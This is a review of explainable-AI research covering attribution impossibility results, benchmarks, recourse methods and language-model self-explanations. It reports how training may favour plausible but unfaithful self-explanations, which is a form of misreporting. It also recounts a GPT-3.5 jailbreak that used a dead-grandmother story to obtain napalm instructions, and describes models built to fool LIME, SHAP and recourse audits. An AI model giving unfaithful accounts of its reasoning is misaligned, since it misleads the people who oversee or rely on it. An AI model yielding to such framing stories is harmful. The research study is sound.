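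Removing a continuous feature by setting it to zero can miss how the model behaves between zero and the feature's actual value. If f(x) = sin(πx) and the input is 1, the output is 0 both with the feature and without it, so LIME would assign the feature no effect, even though the output rises to 1 at x = 0.5.

The rule is a sensible minimum, but it tests methods on models that need no explanation, and a method that passes may still do badly on a neural network. The answer "2 and 5" counts as a failure under the rule, although both answers describe the score correctly. The rule also doesn't identify a single method for real datasets such as COMPAS and German Credit, which mix continuous and discrete features.

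### Attributions that do no better than guessing

The neighbourhood in which an explanation fails could be far from any input the user cares about. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a stronger result about the neighbourhood of the input itself, for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline of one or more records. A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the model simply adds up a function of each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

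Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. The applicant's income is 3, and the explanation compares it with an income of 1. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the score at 3 minus the score at 1. Consider two models:

| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score from model B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Income gets an attribution of 0 in both models, yet a small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Someone who saw only the attribution could not tell whether a rise would help or hurt, and would be wrong to conclude that income had no effect.

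Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to tell apart. They treated the user as running a statistical test, for example of whether the model is insensitive to a feature. Specificity is the probability that the test accepts this when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects it when it is false, both taken for the least favourable model. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

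specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as the income of 1 did, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

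The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so SHAP might still work well on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure its effect on the output, then used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output and, in a separate task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

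These experiments make the theorem much harder to dismiss. They don't show that SHAP is useless for every purpose, because SHAP was designed to divide up the difference between a prediction and an average, and the tests were about small changes to the input. But people often use SHAP to answer questions about such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

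For a small enough change, Gradient still gives a perfect test of whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly with different values. This always works if the model's output can't change too abruptly, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimated that a user would need roughly 20,000 queries to detect, with a sensitivity above 90%, whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a model. A few queries could be enough for the applicant who wants to know about income alone.

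A user could also rely on a promise about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative? (2025)* reaches the same conclusion for local explanations in general. A single explanation reveals nothing about a complex model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. An auditor would then have to check that assertion. The paper argues that current methods would probably not be suitable under the EU AI Act.

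Correlated features create a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In a town where race and postcode match perfectly, a lender can train equally accurate models that use either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change if retraining produces the other model. A ranking that never changes must either be wrong about one of the models or leave race and postcode tied. *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* shows that even one group of correlated features can make ordinary attribution fail, and proposes scoring the group as a whole. The group's score would be sound, but it wouldn't tell an auditor whether the model uses race or postcode.

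### OpenXAI

Before a benchmark can rank methods, its designers must decide what a good explanation should do. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) collected seven real datasets, trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, and compared six attribution methods against a baseline of random scores. They measured faithfulness in eight ways and stability in three.

Six of the faithfulness measures need a known right answer, so the researchers wrote a program, SynthGauss, that generates artificial data. Earlier generators might produce labels that depend on features A and B, but if C and D are correlated with A and B, a model can learn to use C and D instead. The benchmark would then mark a faithful explanation wrong for naming C and D.

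SynthGauss avoids this by making the features independent within well-separated clusters of records. In each cluster, every feature has a 25% chance of mattering, and those that matter get random weights between −1 and 1. The label depends only on those features. The researchers proved that the most accurate model for such data must follow the known answer. But a trained network may fall short of that model, and independent features remove the correlations that make real audits difficult, so success on these data is only a first test of an explanation method.

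For real data, OpenXAI uses the coefficients of the logistic regression as the right answer and compares explanations with them using the six agreement measures from the disagreement study. Two further measures, PGI and PGU, need no right answer. Both add a little noise to some of the features and compute

E|f(x) − f(x′)|

where *x′* is the noisy copy. PGI changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, so a high value is good. PGU changes the remaining features, so a low value is good. The table shows some results for a logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit.

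| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

SHAP seems barely better than random when judged against the coefficients, but these are the same for every applicant, whereas SHAP describes what was unusual about one applicant. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that this standard rewards methods for giving everyone the same explanation, which makes them useless for explaining individual predictions. Rawal, Fu and colleagues make the same criticism in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025).

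Integrated Gradients has a perfect score, but with a baseline of zeros, its standard version would score 0.291. That version multiplies by the input, so for logistic regression it would rank the features exactly as Gradient×Input does. OpenXAI therefore probably used the version without the multiplication, and that choice moved the method from near the bottom of the table to the top.

PGI and PGU test explanations within a fixed neighbourhood, even though they have no fixed right answer. Both add normally distributed noise, much as SmoothGrad and C-LIME do, so they favour methods that describe the effect of small changes. Han and colleagues had shown the problem on the life-expectancy data. When they tested explanations by adding noise to the lowest-ranked features, Gradient and SmoothGrad did best, but when they replaced those features with zero, the other five methods did.

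Rawal and colleagues constructed a case in which PGI gives no information. A model returns 1 if the first of two features is positive and 0 otherwise, and the input is (2, 2). A little noise almost never pushes the first feature below zero, so PGI is 0 both for the right explanation and for one that names the irrelevant second feature. More noise separates the two explanations, but then many of the noisy copies of the input no longer resemble real records. This weakness let PGI and PGU favour decoys when Rawal's team tested them on classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP.

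OpenXAI's stability measures compare the change in an explanation with a small change in the input, the output or the network's internal activity. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method for logistic regression. Stability alone is a weak reason to recommend a method, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable whatever the model did. OpenXAI's comparison between groups is more useful for an audit. On census data, the PGU values of SHAP and Gradient×Input differed noticeably between men and women, so a method that looks acceptable on average may work less well for one group.

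### When the measures disagree

Measures of faithfulness can conflict just as explanations do. Suppose a lender gives a score of 0.6 to anyone with a steady job or a guarantor and adds 0.3 for owning a home. An applicant with all three scores 0.9. One explanation names the job, and another names the home.

| Explanation | Score with only that feature kept | Score with that feature removed |
|---|---|---|
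| Steady job | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Owning a home | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A measure called sufficiency tests how much of the score remains when only the named feature is kept. It ranks the job above the home, because the job alone preserves most of the score. Comprehensiveness tests how much the score falls when the named feature is removed. It ranks the home higher, because removing the home lowers the score, while the guarantor makes up for a missing job. Both rankings are correct, because the two measures test different things.

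Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the input changes. They analysed eight measures, including PGI and PGU, and argued that an explanation alone doesn't determine what it means about the model. A list of important features might mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, so "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone chooses between these interpretations.

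Recent comparisons suggest that such conflicts are common in practice. *DocXEval (2026)*, a study of models that process documents, compares how different measures rank explanation methods. Sensitivity-n had moderate correlations with other measures, of about 0.5 to 0.65, but infidelity and monotonicity had none. *Back to the Baseline (2025)* shows that rankings on two widely used image tests depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI (2024)*, one method came first on one faithfulness measure and 16th on another. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures together with their disagreements. This is more honest than reporting only one, but the loan officer still has to choose.

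Explanations, and the measures used to evaluate them, can be tested more firmly when the correct explanation is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI (2024)* applies measures to transparent models whose correct explanation is known. If a measure gives that explanation less than a perfect score, the measure is flawed. *XAI-Units (2025)* adapts unit tests from software engineering to attribution methods, because most existing measures can show only that one method did better than another. However, a method that passes on small, known models can still fail on a large one.

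For a large model, researchers can change a feature directly and compare the effect with the feature's attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method (2026)* does this for 116 features from inside a language model. For a linear classifier that used these features, the size of the SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.41 for the classifier's own weights. SHAP thus gave a weak indication of which features mattered and no indication of the direction of their effects, much as Bilodeau's theorem would suggest.

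Since no measure suits every purpose, Shanklin and his co-authors proposed justifying the choice by how people will use the explanation. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal and accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors and using a version of the Shapley value to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. The notice would then list the factors with the largest contributions.

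The law narrows the choice of method but doesn't settle it. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a lender may compare an applicant either with those who scored at or just above the passing mark or with all applicants. A lender could therefore give the same person different reasons and comply either way. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notices are also meant to help people improve their applications. The bank's method is complete and linear, so Bilodeau's theorem applies when the model is complex enough. A notice that names income may correctly report how the method divided the score, but it doesn't show that a slightly higher income would have helped.

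## Recourse after an unfavourable decision

An applicant who wants to know what would have secured the loan needs a different kind of explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell people how their circumstances would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. In their example, a person with an annual income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough. A lender can give such an explanation without disclosing how the model works, because it depends only on the model's output for a slightly different record.

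Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Recourse serves only the last purpose, so it has to be a change the person could make, which excludes becoming younger.

Suppose a lender adds income and savings, in suitable units, and approves anyone with a total of at least 10. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3 scores 8, so 2 more of either would secure the loan. SHAP instead measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between this score and a reference score. If the reference were a typical applicant with 6 of each, SHAP would give income −1 and savings −3. Savings account for more of the difference, but raising them is no more effective than raising income by the same amount, and the applicant cannot tell from either attribution that the gap is 2.

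Most methods look for the cheapest sufficient change. They choose the new record *x′* that solves

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = 1 and x′ ∈ A

Here *x* is the applicant's present record, *c* is the cost of getting from one record to the other, f(x′) = 1 means approval, and *A* contains only records the applicant could reach. A yes-or-no condition is awkward for a search that moves in small steps, so the software usually minimises this instead:

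ℓ(f(x′), 1) + λ · c(x, x′)

The first term penalises a record for falling short of approval, and λ sets the weight of the cost. Researchers usually measure cost as a distance. If they add up the sizes of the changes, every way of closing the gap in the example has a cost of 2. With straight-line distance, adding 1 to both income and savings lowers the cost to about 1.4. Neither figure reflects how hard it is for this person to earn or save more.

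### When the lender updates the model

The smallest change that secures approval leaves the applicant exactly at the approval threshold, where a slight update to the model can reverse the decision. Suppose the applicant spends a year raising income from 5 to 7, and the lender meanwhile retrains the model, which now multiplies income by 0.9. The new score is 0.9 × 7 + 3 = 9.3, and the lender rejects the applicant again. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, found that such updates can invalidate the advice of leading methods, and proved that there is a trade-off between the risk of invalidation and how much change the advice requires.

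Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, designed advice to survive any update within a chosen range. Their method, ROAR, looks for the *x′* that minimises

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x′), 1) + λ · c(x, x′)

where *w* stands for the model's weights, δ for a change to them, and Δ for all the changes that the advice should survive. The program finds the change in weights that does the most damage to its current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats. In the loan example, let each weight move by up to 0.1. The worst case is that both fall to 0.9. Income and savings must then total 10/0.9, or about 11.1, so the applicant has to add 3.1 instead of 2.

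The researchers tested ROAR on three datasets, each with two parts that differ in date or in some other way. German Credit has an original and a corrected edition. The second dataset covers 2,102 small-business loans in California from 1989 to 2012, and the third describes 649 students at two Portuguese schools. The researchers computed advice for a model trained on the first part of each dataset and checked it against a model trained on the second. The table gives results for logistic regression. Cost is the sum of the changes, measured mostly in standard deviations.

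| Data | Gradient search: cost, still valid | Integer programming: cost, still valid | ROAR: cost, still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.02, 54% | 0.85, 53% | 3.13, 94% |
| Business loans | 3.57, 31% | 1.50, 16% | 3.14, 98% |
| Students | 8.37, 29% | 5.29, 43% | 10.88, 67% |

Upadhyay and colleagues wrote that ROAR achieves this without substantially raising costs, but on German Credit it tripled them. On the business loans, its costs were lower than the gradient search's only because that search had missed much lower-cost options, which integer programming found. For neural networks, which ROAR approximates with LIME, 22% of its advice on German Credit failed even before the update, and only 72% was valid afterwards. On each of the other two datasets, 97% was valid afterwards.

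The applicant has to do all the extra work for this added safety, although the lender changes the model. A lender could instead promise to honour its original terms for a year, and then adding 2 would still be enough.

### When people miss the target

Applicants can also miss the target themselves. Someone who needs a raise of $500 may get $505 or $499.95. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, calculated how often such errors would spoil the result. If each feature ends up off target by a normally distributed error of typical size σ, the failure rate is approximately

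R(x′) = 1 − Φ( f(x′) / (σ · ‖∇f(x′)‖) )

Here f(x′) is the margin above the approval line, ‖∇f(x′)‖ measures how steeply the score changes with the features, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. In the loan example the steepness is √2. With errors of 0.5, an applicant who aims to add exactly 2 fails half the time. Aiming for 2.3 cuts the failure rate to about 35%, aiming for 2.9 to 10%, and aiming for 3.6 to 1%.

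Their method, PROBE, lets the applicant choose an acceptable failure rate *r*. It minimises

λ₁ · max(0, R(x′) − r) + λ₂ · ℓ(f(x′), s) + λ₃ · d(x, x′)

The first term applies only while the failure rate is above *r*. The second draws the score towards a target *s*, and the third is the cost. The researchers tried PROBE on COMPAS, on Adult (census records labelled by income) and on Give Me Some Credit, which covers 150,000 borrowers. They set *r* to 35% and used errors of about a tenth of each feature's range. These are the results for logistic regression:

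| Data | Gradient search: cost, failures | PROBE: cost, failures | ROAR: cost, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62, 46% | 1.56, 34% | 3.56, 0% |
| COMPAS | 0.22, 47% | 0.63, 28% | 2.99, 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.49, 45% | 0.60, 24% | 1.74, 0% |

The paper's introduction presents PROBE's advice as more robust than ROAR's and as requiring smaller changes from applicants. For these models, the changes were smaller because PROBE allowed far more failures. PROBE has a clearer advantage with neural networks. On Give Me Some Credit, ROAR's advice worked for only 6% of applicants even when they followed it exactly, while PROBE's worked for all of them.

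Random error also describes people's behaviour only roughly. An applicant who falls slightly short of a salary target usually knows it and can keep trying before reapplying. The extra margin matters more for features that people can't measure or control precisely.

### Equal costs that hide an advantage

Auditors can use recourse to look for discrimination. If rejected women have to change much more than rejected men to get a loan, the lender may be treating women unfairly. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a model can pass this check while giving one group a much easier way to get a favourable decision.

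The researchers built neural networks for which a standard search found that both groups needed changes of similar average size to get a favourable decision. After a slight alteration to the records of the favoured group, the same search found that much smaller changes would be enough for that group. In one illustration, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year. The disadvantaged group was women in the German Credit data and communities with a Black majority in Communities and Crime, where the favourable outcome was a prediction of low violent crime.

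| Average cost of recourse | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, as the auditor sees it | 35.7 | 5.7 |
| Favoured group, as the auditor sees it | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Favoured group, after the slight alteration | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Across four search methods, the alteration reduced the change needed for recourse by a factor of between 1.8 and 20. The manipulated networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. They hid the difference between the groups less well from one of the methods, which found a gap of 7 on the Communities and Crime dataset (49.6 versus 42.6).

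The trick works because these searches start from the person's record and take small steps that reduce the objective, stopping when no small step reduces it further. With a linear rule such as the one in the loan example, every starting point leads to an equally good answer. With a neural network, the search can stop at many different points, some much further from the person's record than others, and two almost identical records can lead to different ones. The size of the change that a search reports is therefore only an upper limit on how much the person would have to change.

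An auditor can exploit the same instability by starting the search from a randomly altered record. On the Communities and Crime dataset, this cut the hidden advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also helped, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was 72% accurate instead of 80%. The dishonest lender had to know the auditor's method, as in the group's earlier attack on LIME and SHAP. Slack and colleagues left open whether a network built to work against one search method would also work against another.

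### When other people delete their data

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a lender that deletes someone's records may have to retrain its model. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, found that deleting as few as two training records could invalidate up to 95% of the recourse produced by popular methods. One person's deletion request can therefore undo the explanation another person received.

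Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*, looked for advice that survives the deletion of any *k* records. Checking every possibility directly is hopeless, since there are about 8 trillion ways to delete 5 records from 1,000. Their method, ROCERF, instead estimates how much each record's deletion would change the applicant's score, using the slope of the model's training error. It then requires

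f(x′) + (sum of the k most harmful estimated changes) ≥ δ

where δ allows for errors in the estimates. Suppose the most harmful deletions in the loan example would lower the applicant's score by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. To be safe against any two of them, the applicant needs a margin of 0.05, and so has to add 2.05 instead of 2. For logistic regression, the researchers proved that the extra cost is at most a constant times *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training records. With a large dataset and few deletions, protection should be cheap.

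The experiments involved deleting between 0.5% and 5% of the records at random and retraining the model 100 times for each setting. For logistic regression, ROCERF's advice remained valid nearly every time. Its average cost was 1.35 on German Credit and 1.14 on Adult, compared with 0.82 and 1.04 for an ordinary search. For neural networks, its cost was two to four times that of the ordinary search, and the results were mixed. It did best on a set of bail records but only matched ROAR on Adult. The German Credit test provides little evidence because it had just 27 rejected applicants and every method's advice was valid under heavier deletions.

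Recourse is more likely to remain valid after random deletions than after the worst-case deletions ROCERF is meant to cover. The evidence for the worst case is the proof, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that its assumptions are strong for complex models such as neural networks.

### What recourse reveals about the training data

Recourse can also expose people whose records the lender used for training. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, studied an outsider who knows a person's details, sees the recourse for them, and wants to learn whether they were in the training data. For a hospital's model, this would reveal that the person had been a patient there. Training tends to push the line between approval and rejection away from the training records, so a rejected person who was in the training data may have to change more than a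 similar person who was not. The size of the change is therefore a clue to whether the person was in the data.

The clue was useful on one of three real datasets. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, the best attack correctly identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. Guessing would identify 1% of each group. On Adult and a set of hospital records, the attacks identified at most 1.6% at the same error rate. The best HELOC result also reversed the original reasoning, because shorter distances indicated membership. It used a recourse method based on a generative model, and such models tend to produce records close to their training data.

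The paper describes the leakage as significant, which is fair for HELOC but not for the other two datasets. The risk could still grow with larger models. On artificial data, the attacks became more effective as the number of features increased, and adding capacity to a neural network helped them with 150 features but not with 50.

Differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record can affect the result much, gives a provable limit. For an outsider who must decide between two equally likely possibilities, accuracy can't exceed

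1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The limit is about 55% for ε = 0.1 but 82% for ε = 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues warned that strong privacy makes models less accurate and may also make recourse more expensive.

### Raising the score without improving the odds

All of these methods treat approval as the goal. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, in which people's response to a model changes the outcome it predicts, from gaming, in which only the prediction changes. An applicant who finds better-paid work probably becomes more likely to repay, while one who borrows 2 from a relative for the week of the application reaches the same score of 10 but is no better able to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, described advice that leads to gaming as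 a recommendation to fool the predictor.

Such advice may also stop working once enough people follow it. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit-card accounts to raise a credit score. As more applicants do this, the feature predicts repayment less well, and retraining reduces its weight. If borrowed savings led the lender to cut the weight on savings to 0.6, the applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 5 would score 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8, the same as their original score.

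Avasarala and colleagues modelled this as a loop in which applicants respond to a linear score and the lender retrains on the result. They separated an action's effect on the features from its effect on the true outcome. They proved that if applicants respond weakly enough, repeated retraining settles on a stable model. In experiments that included real credit data, lenders that took these effects into account gave applicants less incentive to game the score.

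*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) concludes that applicants may follow the advice they are given and still fail because their own actions changed the model. It advises lenders against both ordinary counterfactual recourse and causal recourse, which accounts for the effects of one feature on another but still aims to improve the model's score. In one of the ROAR tests, 93% of causal recourse remained valid after the German Credit dataset was corrected, at a cost of 4.73. But that update came from fixing coding errors, so the result is not evidence about updates that applicants cause.

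König and colleagues instead propose recommending only actions that should change the real outcome, and pairing them with a decision system designed to stay accurate after people act. This requires knowing what causes people to repay, which is much harder than predicting whether they will. The objection is also weaker for people whom the model rejected by mistake. They would have repaid anyway, so they have nothing to improve, and a higher score corrects the error.

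### When a language model writes the advice

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how well 20 language models explain refusals. The decisions came from seven sets of rules, including simplified versions of American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. The models only explained the decisions, so a program could calculate exactly whether following an explanation could lead to approval.

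In the loan example, extra income makes up for low savings. Eligibility rules often don't allow this kind of trade-off. One family in the test had assets above the limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough to exclude it. The explanation from the model Gemma-4-12B was true but included only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. When several rules independently exclude someone, advice can work only if it covers at least one changeable fact from each rule. In six of the seven systems, acting on any single correct reason would not have been enough to reverse the decision in at least 95% of such cases.

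For refusals with several possible reasons, the five leading commercial models gave explanations that could lead to approval in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97%, and smaller ones in 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%. Asking a model what the person should change made little difference, but asking it to name every rule behind the refusal added 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%.

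These figures are generous because they count an explanation as successful if any change to the facts it names would lead to approval, even a change it never suggests. Arunkumar also asked 13 of the models to address the person directly, then applied the exact changes they proposed. These changes led to approval in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 95% under the generous measure. The 13 included only two of the commercial models. The cases were combinations of facts drawn from the rules, not a sample of real applicants, so the percentages don't estimate how often official letters mislead people.

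Checking explanations only for accuracy would miss most of these failures. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of whether the stated reasons were correct separated useful from useless explanations with a score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.97.

There is little research on recourse when a language model makes the decision. The closest work is *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which examines models' own accounts of what would have changed their answers. The models tended to propose changes so large that they would obviously reverse the decision, and smaller proposals were less reliable. For example, a model might tell the loan applicant that 20 more in income would be enough, or wrongly say that 1 more would be. The models did not try to predict their own decision on the altered case, and instructing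 them to do so did not significantly improve the results. A lender could catch faulty advice by submitting the altered application to the model before sending the letter.

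## Whether language models explain their own answers faithfully

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model usually produces a fluent explanation, called a self-explanation. If a model recommends rejecting a loan application, its self-explanation might list the words in the application that mattered most, describe the steps that led to the recommendation, or give a change that would have led to approval. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) count all of these as self-explanations, including reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

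Most self-explanations are plausible, meaning they seem right to a person. Plausibility depends partly on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, pointed out that technical terms may convince a layperson even when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is wrong.

Even a doctor can't tell from the text whether a model's explanation is faithful. Lakkaraju told AI2050 that models' explanations convince doctors because they name the features the doctors would have used themselves, but that the output can stay the same when the values of those features change. She gave no figures, but Matton (2025) measured this kind of failure in *Walk the Talk?* by using a second language model to change particular concepts in the questions, then comparing each concept's effect on the answers with what the explanations implied. Some explanations were misleading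 about which evidence had influenced the answers to medical questions, and some hid the influence of bias on a test for social bias.

### Why training may favour plausibility

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju gave two reasons to expect language models to give plausible but unfaithful explanations. The models learn from trillions of words of human writing, so their explanations resemble what a person would write. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The raters don't see the computation behind the text, so they can reward an explanation only for how it reads.

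Their main example is an imaginary model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, which satisfies the physician, but its prediction actually depends on the appointment's day of the week. A rater choosing between that explanation and a truthful one about weekdays would probably prefer the false one.

This is a reasonable conjecture, and the paper presents it as one, without comparing models before and after such training. The paper's demonstration with GPT-3.5 is weak. The model refused a request for instructions to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. It complied when the same request came with a story about a dead grandmother. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the chemical had not been the real reason for the refusal. But the word "napalm" may have caused the refusal, and the story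 may have outweighed it in the second request. Replacing only "napalm" in the first request would have been a better test.

Some evidence also suggests that plausibility and faithfulness can improve together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them, and larger models tended to do better on both, though the sample was small and GPT-4o judged the plausibility. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined successive versions of Olmo 3 and found signs that faithfulness rises during the later stages of training, after the model has learned from general text. Training on human preferences may therefore reward plausibility without making explanations less faithful.

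Some users don't need a faithful explanation. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model has memorised the answer. Agarwal and colleagues argued that developers should decide which properties an explanation needs for each use, and that faithfulness is essential in medicine, finance and law.

### How confident a model is in its explanation

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, compared two methods meant to warn users when a model's explanation is unreliable. The simpler is to ask the model how confident it is in its explanation, from 0 to 100%. The other is to collect several explanations and check whether they agree. The researchers collected these by wording each question ten different ways, or by asking the same question five times with a setting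 that makes the output more random.

For explanations that list important words, they compared the top three words and their order. For explanations in steps, a separate program judged whether each step had an equivalent in the other explanation. The agreement between explanations *a* and *b* is then

(mₐ + m_b) / (nₐ + n_b)

where *n* is the number of steps in an explanation and *m* is the number that have an equivalent in the other. If two of the three steps in one explanation and both steps in the other have equivalents, the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

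The experiments used InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models, and 100 questions from each of five sets of mathematical and commonsense problems. Stated confidence averaged 94% and hardly varied, so it couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. In the paper's example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model has to work out how many Steven has. It correctly answered 28, then gave all of the importance to the words "Jake", "Steven" and "peaches", with 100% confidence. It gave none to the two numbers, which are needed to work out the answer.

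Agreement between explanations was more informative. With InstructGPT, problem sets with more consistent word lists also tended to have more faithful ones, and the same was true of step-by-step explanations for four of the five sets. But these comparisons are between five averages, so they don't show that the more consistent of two explanations for questions in the same set is more likely to be faithful. A model can also repeat the same false explanation, as the epilepsy model would if it named white blood cells every time.

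Tanneru and colleagues also reported that correct answers came with more consistent explanations, but their appendix gives this only limited support. The difference was statistically significant in four of ten comparisons for InstructGPT and in none of ten for GPT-3.5.

Stated confidence may have become more useful since then. In initial experiments with newer models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped more in predicting a model's behaviour when the model expressed higher confidence. But *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes uncertainty expressed in words as a coarser signal than measures based on probabilities or on the meanings of several answers.

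### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanation

The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026. In many earlier tests, researchers planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the explanation mentioned it, or looked for errors in the reasoning. These tests become less informative as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead and make fewer errors. The paper introduces a test that works even when a model makes no mistakes.

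In one version, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, guesses what the first will answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, the predictor should expect a different answer for someone much younger. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

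(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five predictors. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features and came from existing data, which mostly avoided the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP create. Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

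Any sensible explanation might have helped the predictor, whether or not it described what the model did. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each kind of explanation achieved.

| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family |
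|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

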